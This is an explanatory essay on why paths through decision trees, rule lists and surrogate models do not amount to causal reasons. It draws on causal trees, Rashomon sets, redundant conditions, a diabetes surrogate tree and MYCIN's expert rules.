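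Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that influences both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV remains unbiased, because adjusting for smoking blocks the new factor's only path to HIV. The estimate for smoking is now confounded. The estimate for age is also biased, because smoking has become a collider between age and the unmeasured factor, and the analyst has to adjust for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV. So one correct model can contain a sound estimate for one variable and biased estimates for others. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to regression for prediction and for intervention, concludes that each exposure generally needs its own model.

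Researchers disagree about whether the other coefficients are worth interpreting. Westreich and Greenland accept that they can be direct effects if the diagram is right. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a 2025 guide for anthropologists, recommends not interpreting them. The fallacy persists, and Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, complain that readers who are told low education is a "risk factor" for poor blood sugar control may conclude that education programmes would improve it. They still think such studies are useful when a disease is new, as with early work on severe COVID-19, provided nobody mistakes the resulting hypotheses for findings.

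Readers can make the same mistake with a tree, even though it has no coefficients. Each split compares people who gave the same answers at the splits above it, so it adjusts for whatever variables the algorithm put there. In the smoking example, a split on smoking at the top of the tree would compare 14% with 8%. Nothing confounds smoking in that example, so this difference is its total effect. Below a split on hypertension, the same split would compare 20% with 20% in one branch, or 5% with 5% in the other. All of these comparisons are accurate, but only the one at the top is a guide to what preventing smoking would do. The algorithm chose the order of the splits by Gini impurity, which doesn't take causal order into account.

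A regression applies the same adjustment to everyone, but in a tree the adjustment can change from branch to branch, and in a rule list each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier rules. Reading a tree's splits as causes therefore requires a separate causal argument for each split.

### What permits a causal reading

Randomisation is the most secure basis for reading a split as causal. A hypothetical trial, which would be unethical to run, could give insulin to 500 of 1,000 such patients, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. Random assignment would spread diabetics about evenly across the two groups, whether or not anyone had recorded who they were. In the diabetes world, about 50 people in each group would become ill. In the insulin world, about 150 of the treated and 31 of the untreated would. The tree's split on insulin would then estimate the drug's effect,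 as in a randomised trial of penicillin.

Without a trial, an analyst can try to compare like with like. If the hospital had recorded diabetes, she could take the risk among untreated patients in each group and weight it by the size of the group:

P(ill if nobody takes insulin)
= P(ill | no insulin, diabetes) × P(diabetes) + P(ill | no insulin, no diabetes) × P(no diabetes)

In the diabetes world, this correctly gives 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10, or 100 patients. In the insulin world, the 40 untreated diabetics are no sicker than anyone else, and the same calculation correctly gives about 62 patients.

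The calculation works only under assumptions that Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo list. One is exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients in the same group would have had the same risk under the same treatment. This is doubtful even when diabetes is recorded, because the 40 diabetics who did not take insulin may have had milder diabetes than the 160 who did. If so, their outcomes are poor evidence of how the 160 would have fared without insulin, and a yes-or-no column for diabetes is not enough to make the two groups comparable.

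Positivity means that every group contains both treated and untreated people. The diabetes example fails this when the question is what would happen if everyone took insulin, because nobody without diabetes takes it. Their outcomes on insulin therefore can't be calculated from the table. Another assumption, consistency, requires "takes insulin" to be defined clearly enough that the recorded outcomes show what the treatment does. The treatment must also come before the disease.

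Exchangeability is the difficult assumption because the data cannot confirm it. Its justification has to come from knowledge of how patients got their treatment, often set out as a diagram like the one above. Carriero and colleagues point out that such a diagram rarely exists for a clinical model with many variables, and that the assumptions typically hold for at most one of those variables.

### Trees that split on treatment effects

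If only one variable can be read causally, an obvious response is to build the tree around it. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) does this with what it calls causal trees. The analyst names a treatment in advance, and the tree then divides people by their other features. Each leaf contains an estimated effect, which is the average outcome of its treated members minus that of its untreated members.

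Changing the target can produce a completely different tree. Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients a drug or a placebo. Half of the patients are older, and half of each age group take a daily vitamin.

| Group | Ill on placebo | Ill on drug | Ill overall | Effect of drug (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 42% | 46% | −8 |
| Younger | 20% | 12% | 16% | −8 |
| Vitamin users | 35% | 21% | 28% | −14 |
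| Everyone else | 35% | 33% | 34% | −2 |

An ordinary tree would split on age, which separates 46% from 16%. Splitting on age does little for a causal tree because the drug helps both age groups equally. The simplest causal tree picks the split with the highest average squared effect. That average is 0.0064 after a split on age, the same as with no split, and 0.0100 after a split on vitamins.

There is a complication, which is that nobody ever observes a treatment effect. Each patient got either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two outcomes that define the effect is always missing, and the estimates in small leaves can be extreme by luck. An algorithm that searches for extreme estimates will tend to find the lucky ones. Athey and Imbens therefore divide the data in two, using one part to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects in the finished leaves. They call this "honest"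 estimation. The score for choosing splits also changes, to

(1/N) Σ τ̂(xᵢ)² − (2/N) Σ [S²(treated)/p + S²(untreated)/(1 − p)]

where τ̂ is the estimated effect in a person's leaf, N is the number of people used to build the tree and p is the share treated. The second sum runs over the leaves, and S² is the variance of the outcomes in a leaf. The first part rewards differences in effect and the second penalises noise.

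A causal tree may contain a split where the effect is the same on both sides. If a feature divides a leaf evenly and cuts the variance of outcomes by more than half, the split lowers the penalty and improves the tree's score. So even in a tree built to find differences in effect, a reader has to compare the estimates in the leaves before concluding that the effect differs.

In simulations with 2, 10 and 20 features, the honest method, which uses separate data to choose the splits and estimate the effects, produced 90% confidence intervals that contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time. Using the same data for both tasks reduced this to 80% to 85%. However, trees that used all the data for both tasks had errors 7% to 24% smaller.

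None of this removes confounding. Athey and Imbens assume either a randomised treatment or that the recorded features account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. An analyst who ran their method on the original insulin table, with insulin as the treatment, would estimate an effect of about 24 percentage points in the diabetes world, where the true effect is zero.

Rule lists also have a causal version. In *Causal Falling Rule Lists*, Fulton Wang and Rudin (2015) order the rules from largest estimated effect to smallest, so the people expected to benefit most come first. Like Athey and Imbens, they assume that adjusting for the recorded features removes all confounding, but they use the same data to choose the rules and estimate the effects.

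Wang and Rudin's example uses the hourly wages of 7,548 people in a 1995 US survey, with being male as the "treatment". The estimated effect is $5.49 an hour for white people in professional occupations, the group covered by the top rule, and $0.55 for the bottom group. Separately matching similar men and women gave estimates of $4.01 and $0.75. Wang and Rudin attribute the inflated figures to the requirement that effects decrease down the list.

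They also admit that nobody could carry out this treatment. Another difficulty is that Athey and Imbens require features that the treatment cannot have affected, and a person's gender may well affect their occupation. Comparing men and women within an occupation leaves out whatever part of the wage gap comes from men and women working in different jobs.

Tong Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Causal Rule Sets for Identifying Subgroups with Enhanced Treatment Effect*, look for a single group in which a treatment works unusually well, and allow several short rules to define it. Their model for a yes-or-no outcome is

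log-odds = v·x + γ₀T + γ₁A + γ₂TA

where T is 1 for treated people, A is 1 for people who satisfy at least one rule, and v·x covers the other features. The coefficient γ₂ measures the extra effect of treatment inside the group. They hold back a fifth of the data to measure the size and effect of the group they found. This guards against flattering results, although it differs from Athey and Imbens's division, because the same data still determine both the rules and the model's coefficients.

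In one of Wang and Rudin's datasets, people said whether they would accept a coupon in various driving situations. The treatment was whether the shop lay in the direction they were already driving. The effect was especially large in 8.9% of cases, where a shop in that direction raised acceptance by 40 percentage points. Those were snowy situations in which either the driver was 45 or younger and had somewhere to be, or the passengers were not friends. Wang and Rudin added the plausible explanation that people dislike detours in snow, which is not part of the rules.

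### The features still have no causal reading

In the drug trial above, the drug works much better for people who take a daily vitamin, but this does not show that prescribing vitamins with the drug would help. Suppose that vitamin users remember to take their pills, while the others forget most doses of the drug. Then the vitamin itself does nothing. The trial randomised the drug, so the 14 and the 2 are sound estimates of what prescribing it does in each group. But because the trial did not randomise the vitamins, it does not show that they caused the difference between the groups.

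Epidemiologists call this effect modification and distinguish it from interaction. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* explains the difference with nutrition in childhood and adulthood. Interaction means that the effect of changing adults' diets on diabetes would depend on what diet we had given them as children. Effect modification means that that effect differs between adults who in fact ate well as children and adults who did not. Only interaction is a claim about what changing childhood diets would do, but the leaves of a causal tree are evidence of effect modification.

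Westreich and Greenland had reached the same conclusion for regression. In their stroke example, the unmeasured factor could be the only reason the effect of HIV differs between smokers and non-smokers, in which case giving up smoking would not change that effect. The two ideas are still easy to confuse. In 2026, *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* examined 107 studies that treated race or ethnicity as an effect modifier. In 23 of them, the researchers described their approach only with a term such as "interaction" or "stratification", so it is unclear which question they were asking.

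A causal tree can be unreliable even as a description of who benefits. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studies a randomised treatment with the same effect on everyone, which should be the easiest case. Because the effect doesn't vary, the split scores reflect only noise. The algorithm then often splits off a tiny group at the edge of the data, where a few unusual outcomes can look like a large effect.

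The largest error anywhere in such a tree can provably shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. Four times as much data halves the typical error of an ordinary average, but no guarantee of that kind, even a much weaker one, holds for the tree's largest error. Honest estimation barely helps, because the second sample also has few people in the tiny leaf. The error averaged over all patients can still be small, so a tree may pass an overall test and be badly wrong about a particular patient.

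The proof covers trees whose leaves can be as small as a single case, but analysts usually set a higher minimum. Athey and Imbens required at least 25 treated and 25 untreated people per leaf in their simulations. Cattaneo and colleagues reply that a fixed minimum does not solve the problem, because the minimum would have to grow with the sample, and that a large minimum can blur real differences. That seems a fair description of the trade-off, but it does not establish how bad the errors are at the settings people normally use. The proof does show that a causal tree can divide patients into groups with apparently different effects when the treatment works equally well for all of them.

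## Computational results: rival trees, redundant conditions and imitation models

### Many trees that fit equally well

The insulin tree could easily have split on a different variable. Suppose that in the diabetes world, where unrecorded diabetes causes the kidney disease and insulin is harmless, the hospital also records who attends an eye clinic that only diabetics use. Of the 200 diabetics, 160 attend, and 150 of those also use insulin. Diabetics have a 30% risk whether or not they attend, so 48 of the 160 clinic patients have kidney disease, the same number as among the 160 insulin users. Splitting on the clinic therefore gives the same Gini impurity as splitting on insulin, and the algorithm must break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever column comes first. If 49 of the clinic patients had kidney disease, it would have chosen the clinic.

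Both trees give most diabetics the same 30%, but one would lead a reader to think the reason was their insulin, and the other their eye appointments.

Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, called this problem the Rashomon effect in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, restate his point that a dataset does not have one "best" explanation, because many different models can predict it equally well.

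Xin and colleagues were the first to list all the good trees for real datasets, using a program called TreeFARMS. They score a tree by

score = share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of an extra leaf. A tree counts as good if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the best possible score. Suppose the best tree has five leaves and gets 30% of cases wrong, and each leaf costs 0.01. Its score is 0.35. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.385, so another five-leaf tree could get 33.5% of cases wrong and still count as good.

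With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four, according to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), so trying them all is hopeless. TreeFARMS therefore uses bounds to abandon unfinished trees, as CORELS does with lists, but it keeps every tree within the limit instead of searching for the best one.

On Monk2, a small benchmark, Xin and colleagues found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. On the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended, about a trillion trees came within 15% of the best score. Analysts sometimes check whether a tree is stable by retraining it on random subsets of the data, but this finds very few of the good trees. On Monk2, methods that retrain in this way found around 20,000 distinct trees, and most of the trees that the rival methods found did not score well enough to count as good.

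### What the counts include

These totals exaggerate the variety, because the definition includes trees with pointless splits. For the insulin table, with the settings used for the Monk2 count (λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1), the best yes-or-no model answers "no" for everyone and scores 0.11 (0.10 for errors plus 0.01 for its one leaf), so the limit is 0.121. A tree that splits on insulin, or even on the last digit of the patient's record number, and answers "no" in both leaves scores 0.12, so it counts as good.

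Many other trees differ only in how someone has drawn them. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that several trees can have exactly the same decision boundary. The strep tree is an example. It splits on penicillin first and then, for patients who took it, on whether the strain is resistant. Here is the same model with the questions in the other order:

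```
Resistant strain?
|
+-- yes: 40%
|
+-- no: penicillin?
    |
    +-- yes: 90%
    |
    +-- no: 40%
```

Both trees predict the same chance of a quick recovery for every possible patient. If a patient has a resistant strain and took no penicillin, both give her a 40% chance, but the original tree does so because she took no penicillin and the redrawn tree because her strain is resistant.

For anyone reading reasons off a path, this case seems worse to me than a tie between two columns usually is, because more data could break a tie between insulin and the eye clinic.

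The two versions of the strep tree make the same predictions, so no amount of data could favour one over the other. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast test for such pairs. Two trees are equivalent if no case could follow a path in one and a path in the other that lead to different predictions.

Defenders of paths can correctly reply that the hospital installed one particular tree, and that the path through it describes how the prediction came about. But treating that path as the reason makes the reason depend on the order in which an algorithm happened to consider the columns, which is rarely what a patient wants to know when she asks why.

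### What agreement among good trees would show

If one tree is partly an accident, we can look at all the good ones instead. Xin and colleagues calculate how heavily each good tree relies on a feature and report the lowest and highest values. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the features recording how often they went to bars were the most important in every good tree. In the COMPAS data, features that count prior offences were very important in some good trees.

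When the good trees all rely on the same feature, as in the bar survey, no tree of the permitted kind predicts nearly as well without relying on it. The feature's presence is therefore not the result of column order or a greedy algorithm's early mistake. The set of good trees also seems fairly stable. When Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a similar survey, trees that had done well usually still did well, although the best tree could change.

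But all these trees learn from the same columns. In the diabetes world without the eye clinic, insulin is the only column that indicates diabetes, so any tree that separates high risks from low ones about as well as possible has to use it. The trees would all agree on insulin even though it does nothing to the kidneys. Adding the clinic column would end the agreement without changing anything about kidney disease.

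Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier example, smoking causes kidney disease, but a good tree can leave it out by splitting on hypertension. Rival trees also don't refute each other. The insulin tree and the clinic tree both report true frequencies, and a doctor who saw both might think of diabetes sooner than one who saw only the insulin tree.

Newer programs make such comparisons easier. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists good trees in order of quality, so a user can stop the search at any time. It also searches the list for trees that are both accurate and fair. The PRAXIS program of Heile and colleagues finds nearly all the good trees with far less time and memory than exact methods. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) checks decisions against a set of near-optimal trees without listing them.

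Heile and colleagues suggest that users could pick a tree consistent with their causal hypotheses. This is a sensible way to choose a model because it loses little accuracy and avoids rules that experts know to be misleading. But the choice provides no evidence for the hypotheses when trees that contradict them fit the data equally well.

### Conditions that do no work

Even when everyone agrees on the tree, a path through it can contain conditions that make no difference to the answer. Suppose a hospital isolates anyone with a fever or a rash:

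```
Fever?
|
+-- yes: isolate
|
+-- no: rash?
    |
    +-- yes: isolate
    |
    +-- no: do not isolate
```

A patient has a rash but no fever, and her path through the decision tree is "no fever, rash, so isolate". The rash alone is enough, since she would be isolated with or without a fever, but the path makes the lack of a fever look like a reason to isolate her.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use the abstract version of this tree, "x₁ or x₂", against Breiman's remark that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". They compare each path with a minimal sufficient reason, which they call a PI-explanation. For a case v with prediction c, a set S of features is sufficient if, for every possible case x,

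if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then the model predicts c for x.

A sufficient set S is minimal if no smaller subset of S is also sufficient. For the patient with the rash, {fever, rash} is sufficient but not minimal, and {rash} is both sufficient and minimal.

A condition is redundant if every path to the opposite answer conflicts with at least one of the other conditions. In the example, only one path ends in "do not isolate", and it requires the patient to have no rash. Her rash rules out that path whether or not she has a fever, so "no fever" is redundant.

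A path can contain many redundant conditions. Suppose a pharmacy system raises an alert when a patient takes drugs A and B together, or C and D together. A patient takes A, C and D. Her path may be "takes A, does not take B, takes C, takes D", although C and D alone trigger the alert. With more pairs of drugs, a path can include every drug in the system while the minimal reason still contains two. Izza and colleagues show that this happens even in trees where removing any question would cause errors, because each case has to pass through earlier questions before reaching the ones that matter.

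Minimal reasons also solve part of the problem with the redrawn strep tree. The patient with a resistant strain and no penicillin has two minimal sufficient reasons for her predicted 40%: {no penicillin} and {resistant strain}. Her path in each drawing shows only one of them, but both drawings yield the same two reasons because the definition depends only on the model's predictions.

### How common idle conditions are

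Izza and colleagues learned trees from 80 public datasets with two programs, IAI, which aims for optimal trees, and ITI, which grows a tree and then prunes it. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one idle condition. The share varied a great deal:

| Dataset | IAI paths with idle conditions | ITI paths with idle conditions |
|---|---|---|
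| adult | 33% | 75% |
| compas | 17% | 66% |
| heart-c | 36% | 87% |
| lending | 73% | 69% |
| mushroom | 80% | 50% |
| letter | 1% | 6% |

These figures are shares of paths, so they don't show how many patients or borrowers would get a reason with redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues also measured how much of the feature space the affected paths cover, and got averages of 20.1% and 37.7%. These averages don't measure the number of people affected either, because the feature space contains every possible combination of values, including some that no real person has.

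*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of redundant condition. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its rule already implies it, as "over 40" is in "over 40 and over 50". It is globally redundant if the rest of its rule does not imply it, but other rules already give the same answer for the cases it excludes. "No fever" is globally redundant because the fever rule already isolates the patients it excludes.

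They tested 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. The check ran out of time on 21 of them, and all of the other 175 had at least one globally redundant condition. So did 135 of 177 trees from IAI. In the affected trees, about a third of the conditions were globally redundant for scikit-learn and about a tenth for IAI. Optimising a tree therefore seems to reduce redundancy but not eliminate it.

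Among trees that predict a number, by contrast, none of the scikit-learn trees that finished had a globally redundant condition, and only 2 of 28 IAI trees did. Siala and colleagues explain that this kind of redundancy occurs only when two leaves give exactly the same answer, which is rare when the answer is a number.

This limits the objection considerably. Many of the trees that people read as explanations report risks, such as 30% and 6.2%, and in such a tree nearly every condition affects the number. The insulin condition is redundant when the tree predicts only yes or no, because the prediction is "no" for everybody, but it is the only reason for the 30% when the tree reports a risk. The redundancy returns when a hospital turns risks into decisions, for example by treating everyone above 20%.

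Rule lists have a similar difficulty with "else". In the CORELS tutorial's list, the 24-year-old from the western states reaches the third rule, which predicts that people who wear glasses do not like sports. Strictly, her reason is "not over 25, not in the east, wears glasses". But the first two rules also predict that people do not like sports, so wearing glasses is sufficient for the prediction. If either rule had made the opposite prediction, her not meeting its condition would have been part of the reason. A reader has to check every earlier rule to find out which conditions are needed.

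Siala and colleagues note that finding a minimal sufficient reason for a rule list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list. *No silver bullet* (2023) concludes that people cannot be expected to extract such reasons by eye, even from models considered interpretable. It also concedes that software can usually extract them quickly, and treats this as a good argument for using these models.

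Removing redundant conditions from a rule makes it shorter and more accurate about the model, but the rule still explains only the model's prediction. The same is true of "uses insulin", which has a single condition and cannot be shortened.

### A diagonal boundary

Sometimes no single path can express the pattern the tree has learned. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of two groups of points separated by the line y = x. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it can only make horizontal and vertical cuts. It has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which Sheh and Monteath say breaks a simple idea into many rules.

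Suppose household income and spending are both spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and a model has to predict who spends more than they earn. One way to build the tree is to divide incomes into k equal bands and split each band by whether spending is above the band's midpoint. The tree then has 2k leaves and misclassifies 1/(4k) of households, so an error rate of 1% takes 25 bands and 50 leaves. One leaf is "income between $40,000 and $44,000, spending over $42,000, so overspends".

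Nothing special happens at $42,000. Removing redundant conditions helps only a little, because the rule still needs every number except the lower limit on income. The tree is 99% accurate, but a reader could study any of its rules without discovering that the question is whether spending exceeds income. Adding a column for spending minus income would reduce the tree to a single split. A tree's readability therefore depends partly on whether someone has already guessed which quantity matters.

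### Surrogate trees and fidelity

The trees discussed so far make the predictions themselves. A surrogate tree only imitates another model, so its path may not explain even that model's prediction.

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the original model's on a set of test cases. The simplest version is the share of cases where the two agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a surrogate that matches a bad model on every case, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

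A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still use different information. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, a complex model flags the 160 who attend the eye clinic, and the surrogate is a tree that flags the 160 who use insulin. The groups share 150 people, so the models disagree about only 20 patients and fidelity is 98%. If we used the surrogate to explain why the complex model flagged a patient in both groups, we would say it was because she uses insulin. That would be false, because the complex model would still flag her if someone changed the insulin entry in her record.

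Sheh and Monteath call this kind of explanation a "post-hoc rationalisation", as opposed to an "introspective" one that comes from the process that made the decision. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have, and that repeated testing is generally the only way to find out where a rationalisation departs from the model. They still accept rationalisations for some purposes, such as making a service robot's behaviour less puzzling to the people around it.

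### The nail-fungus branch

The best case for surrogates comes from Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*. They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, to predict which patients would be diagnosed with type II diabetes. The data covered 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 382 features each. On held-out patients, the forest had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a rule list and 0.70 for a single tree.

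Bastani and colleagues then extracted a surrogate tree from the forest. An ordinary tree learner soon runs short of cases, because each split leaves fewer patients in each group. To avoid this, at each node they generated 1,000 artificial patients who would reach it, classified them with the forest, and used the results to choose the next split. The resulting tree had higher fidelity than either a rule list or an ordinary tree. They also proved that, as the number of artificial patients grows, the tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. This proof concerns sampling error, so it does not show that the forest works the way the tree does.

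One branch of the tree surprised the three physicians who examined it. The branch covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol who had not had a pre-operative medical exam. The tree classified these patients as at high risk of diabetes by default, but at low risk if they had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or took arthritis medication. The physicians knew of no way in which any of these protects against diabetes, and nail fungus is, if anything, more common in diabetics.

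They suggested that people with more diagnoses see their doctors more often. A doctor who regularly sees an older patient with high cholesterol will probably recommend changes that help prevent diabetes, while a patient who doesn't visit gets no such advice. Bastani and colleagues tested this on 9,370 patients of 375 other providers, again looking at people over 50 with high cholesterol. Diabetes was more common among those with no visits in the past year than among those with one, and it became more common again beyond one visit.

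This fits the physicians' idea but doesn't establish it, because the records did not include the preventive advice. The same pattern could appear if people who have avoided doctors for a year tend to come back only when they feel ill. Still, a hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might withdraw it from patients whose risk is low only because they have been receiving it.

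### Whether simple models expose faults

Defenders of simple models can fairly count the nail-fungus branch as a success, because the tree exposed a fault in the forest and the data. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the data, and the tree for a second provider showed a similar one involving chest pain, muscle pain and antidepressants. Ranking features by their overall influence on the forest would have missed the nail-fungus pattern, since none of the features in the branch was among the top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with diabetes across all patients (0.008) but a negative one in the subgroup (−0.098).

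The physicians, however, refused to accept the branch as a reason and looked for another explanation, using medical knowledge and then new data. If they had read the branch as an explanation of the outcome, they would have concluded that nail fungus protects people from diabetes.

They were also lucky that the rule looked strange. A rule linking insulin to kidney disease would look sensible to many readers, and it could be just as confounded as the nail-fungus rule. The forest might also have faults in the cases where the surrogate fails to match it. Bastani and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they suggest that, if an expert approves the surrogate's reasoning, the hospital can use the forest with confidence that it is probably free of serious bias or confounding.

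The study itself illustrates how natural the causal reading is. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students a quiz to test whether they could understand the tree. For one question, the students read about a hospital programme to help smokers quit and had to say which patients it should target, "according to the decision tree", to reduce diabetes risk. The question was meant to test whether they could find the group for which the tree uses smoking as a feature. But a tree can omit smoking from a branch where quitting would help, as the hypertension example showed, and include it where quitting would do nothing.

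People can also design surrogates to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a rule list can closely match an unfair model's decisions while appearing considerably fairer than the model is.

One response, which Cynthia Rudin has championed, is to use simple models for important decisions from the start. This removes the gap between the surrogate and the model, so the path at least describes the real calculation. Rival trees and idle conditions remain, but are much easier to investigate in a small tree than in a forest. Izza and colleagues' program for removing idle conditions took less than a third of a second per tree on average.

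## Case reports from medicine: an expert's rule, an asthma rule and a COVID-19 tree

The rules discussed so far mostly came from algorithms that count cases, but rules that experts write can leave out just as much. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the organisms behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It used about 400 if-then rules based on the knowledge of medical experts. One was "if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

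This is sound advice, and there is a good reason for it, but the reason is not in the rule.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" As Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. He supplied the missing steps in a report on MYCIN's rules, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982):

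```
tetracycline in a young child
--> the drug binds to growing bone (chelation)
--> the teeth become discoloured
--> an undesirable change to the body
--> do not give tetracycline
```

The first steps in the chain are chemical, and the last depends on a social fact, that people don't want permanently blackened teeth. The rule contains only the two ends of the chain.

A doctor who knows the middle of the chain also knows when to break the rule. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill the child but the infection might, so if no other drug is available, the doctor may have to accept the stained teeth. Someone who has only the rule can't work this out, because a rule against a drug that could kill the patient would have the same form. Clancey's later accounts also put the age limit at 7 instead of 8, and a reader who doesn't know the reason for the rule can't tell from its wording whether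 the difference matters.

If a hospital's doctors all obey the rule, a tree grown on their records to predict who gets tetracycline will split on age and predict that no child under 8 gets the drug. This describes exactly what the doctors prescribe, but the records will contain no children with teeth stained by tetracycline, because the doctors have prevented it. The tree's rule will be almost the same as the expert's, even though only the expert's is based on a causal reason.

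The experts may have done nothing wrong by leaving the reason out. Clancey found that when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or took so long and sounded so tentative that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. They didn't need those steps, because the chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child. A doctor who has learned the rule can go straight from the child's age to the decision.

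A justification also has no obvious stopping point. One could ask how the drug binds to bone, then which molecules are involved, and Clancey says the explanation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonding. He thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already accept, and almost nobody asks why black teeth are undesirable. Every explanation leaves out some of the causal story, so a rule can't fairly be faulted for that alone, but the tetracycline rule can be faulted for leaving out all of it.

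Clancey sorts the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds, only one of which is causal. Some rules identify an organism by its known properties, some follow from a definition, and some rest on facts about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Stating the property, definition or fact is enough to justify these rules. The fourth kind rests on a causal argument, and the cause may be in either half of the rule. Some of MYCIN's rules go from a symptom to the disease that caused it, but more go from an earlier problem to the disease it led to. All these rules have the same if-then form, so a reader must already know some medicine to tell which kind a rule is.

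### What the tutor couldn't teach

MYCIN's designers wanted it to explain itself, and in one sense it did this very well. In one consultation, it asks whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). If the user types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN replies that the answer is needed to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids. A third brings up a rule that, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, having received steroids is evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

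The answers accurately describe how the program reasoned, and so explain its prediction, but they leave out why steroids are relevant to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this, so further questions could not have revealed it.

Clancey discovered the gap when he tried to teach with the rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It taught MYCIN's rules, using about 200 additional rules on how to conduct a lesson. He had expected simply to apply an existing explanation facility, and was surprised by how little it could help a student.

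*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session in which a student suggests that the bacterium *Neisseria* might be causing an infection. When asked for evidence, the student cites the patient's age, 34. GUIDON, the tutoring program, replies that the age is not evidence for *Neisseria*. MYCIN did have a rule that *Neisseria* is one of the likely organisms if the patient is between 15 and 55, but the rule had other conditions, and MYCIN had not yet determined whether they were met. GUIDON therefore treated no conclusion about *Neisseria* as justified. Clancey considered the student's answer reasonable.

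To see why GUIDON couldn't do better, compare another of MYCIN's rules that mentions age. It has five conditions:

1. the infection is meningitis;
2. only circumstantial evidence is available;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17;
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for the bacterium *Diplococcus* or for *E. coli*. The first three conditions control when the program considers the rule. The fourth, age, keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth is causally connected to the bacteria, because alcoholics have weaker defences and are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria into the lungs. So age is evidence in the *Neisseria* rule but only controls what the program asks in this one, even though it is written the same way in both.

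The age condition here affects the answer, since the rule won't apply to a 16-year-old, whereas the idle conditions in decision trees have no effect. A program that simplified this rule by looking only at its inputs and outputs would have to keep the age condition and the three conditions that control timing, so it would not reveal that alcoholism is the only medical reason on the list.

Clancey eventually produced explanations for 40 of the meningitis rules. He wrote a program that removed the timing and screening conditions, which in the vast majority of cases left only one condition, and then matched what was left to a standard account of how an infection proceeds: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies there and produces symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program's output was that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs.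 This explains the rule, but the reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. The explanation came from the account of infection that Clancey had added. When he rebuilt MYCIN as a program better suited to teaching, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for.

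The only evidence that students struggled is a lesson that went wrong and Clancey's own difficulties as a newcomer to medicine, so we can't tell how much less a class would learn from rules alone than from rules with reasons. A reason can also evidently help people learn a rule without being true. In Clancey's example, medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests a bacterial infection by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited this account, but Clancey says it still works as a memory aid.

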